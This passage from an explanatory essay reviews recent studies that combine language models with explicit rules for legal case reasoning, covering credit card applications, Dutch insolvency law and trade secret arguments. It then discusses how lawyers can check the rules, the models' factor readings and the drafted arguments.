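*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to credit card applications. The new application comes as a list of factors, but the past ones are plain text. A language model judges whether the new application's factors cover everything in each past application and, if so, which of those factors the past application contains. Explicit rules then decide the outcome, starting from a default such as rejection. A past application can override the default, or a less specific past application, if its outcome is different.

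In their example, one past applicant had a limited credit history and was rejected. Another had a limited history and a low income, but also a stable job, and was approved. The new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The rules exclude the second past case because it contains factors that the new one lacks, so they follow the first and reject the application. CATO would have let the applicant distinguish the first case by pointing to her good relationship with the bank, but these rules ignore which side a factor favours.

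The combined system did better than a single prompt containing all the cases when the new application had many factors, but worse when it had few. The test was also fairly favourable to the combined system. The correct answer was defined as the one the explicit rules would produce from perfect factor lists. A language model wrote the past cases, and the researchers kept only those from which a model could recover the intended factors.

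This design is attractive because nobody has to code the past cases in advance. If a new application raises a new factor, the model can look for it in the past cases. A program for car searches could likewise reread *Carroll* for facts about privacy, although Bench-Capon's warning about analysing old cases in later terms would still apply.

Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, used real law and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Dutch law lets the person who manages a bankrupt company's assets undo certain earlier transactions that harmed its creditors. For example, a director might sell himself the company car and set the price against a loan he says he made to the company. The researchers wrote the statutory conditions as a program, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Language models extract the dates and other facts. They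 also use passages retrieved from 846 Dutch judgments to decide whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors and whether the parties knew or should have known that it would.

On ten test cases, the system handled most of the conditions reasonably well but struggled with knowledge. That condition leaves more room for error because it requires eight yes-or-no answers, while voluntariness and harm require one each. Retrieving more judgments had no clear effect on accuracy, so it is uncertain how much the models gained from the precedents, though ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

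In this system, the explicit rules apply the statute, but the language model still compares the case with precedents, so the system does not test CATO-style comparison. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes another design for statutes, in which models match the facts of a criminal case to the elements of an offence. A solver then checks whether the statute applies and identifies any conflicting facts or conditions for the models to recheck.

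None of these experiments tests all three parts together on real trade secret opinions. Zhang and Ashley suggest extending their reflective method to full legal documents, but they have tested it only on lists of factors. To restore matters of degree, Gray and colleagues have used language models to estimate how strongly a factor is present, according to Fungwacharakorn and colleagues. The University of Pittsburgh School of Law lists a 2025 paper by Gray's group on generating arguments from such estimates. This work could eventually help the valve company's lawyer, who needs to distinguish a three-year copying job from an afternoon's work.

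### What can a reader check?

The rules are the easiest part to check, as they were in CATO. Given the same factors, they always produce the same distinctions, and the program won't leave out F22 just because that factor is linked to an issue by an unusual path.

Errors in reading are more serious, because the rules will apply a wrong factor as faithfully as a right one. Suppose a model reads each factor correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. For two cases with four factors each, it will get all eight right in only about 66 percent of pairs. (This is still well above 34 percent, the best score on the third task, where the models started from perfect lists.)

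A developer could require the model to quote a sentence from the case for every factor it reports. A lawyer could then check in a minute whether the sentence supports the factor. If the model overlooked a factor, there would be no sentence to check, and the lawyer would have to read the case herself to find it. Zhang and Ashley propose probes as another source of evidence for audits, but they haven't tested the probes on real opinions.

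The final text can also depart from the program's results, for instance by attributing a factor to the wrong case or leaving out a distinction. A reader can check the text against the factor lists, and a second program can do much of this checking, as GPT-4.1 did in the pipeline. If the draft describes both plaintiffs as having taken security measures but F6 appears on only one list, the second program can reject the draft before a lawyer sees it. An argument that names all the right factors but overstates what the precedent decided is harder to catch, because its factors would still match both lists.
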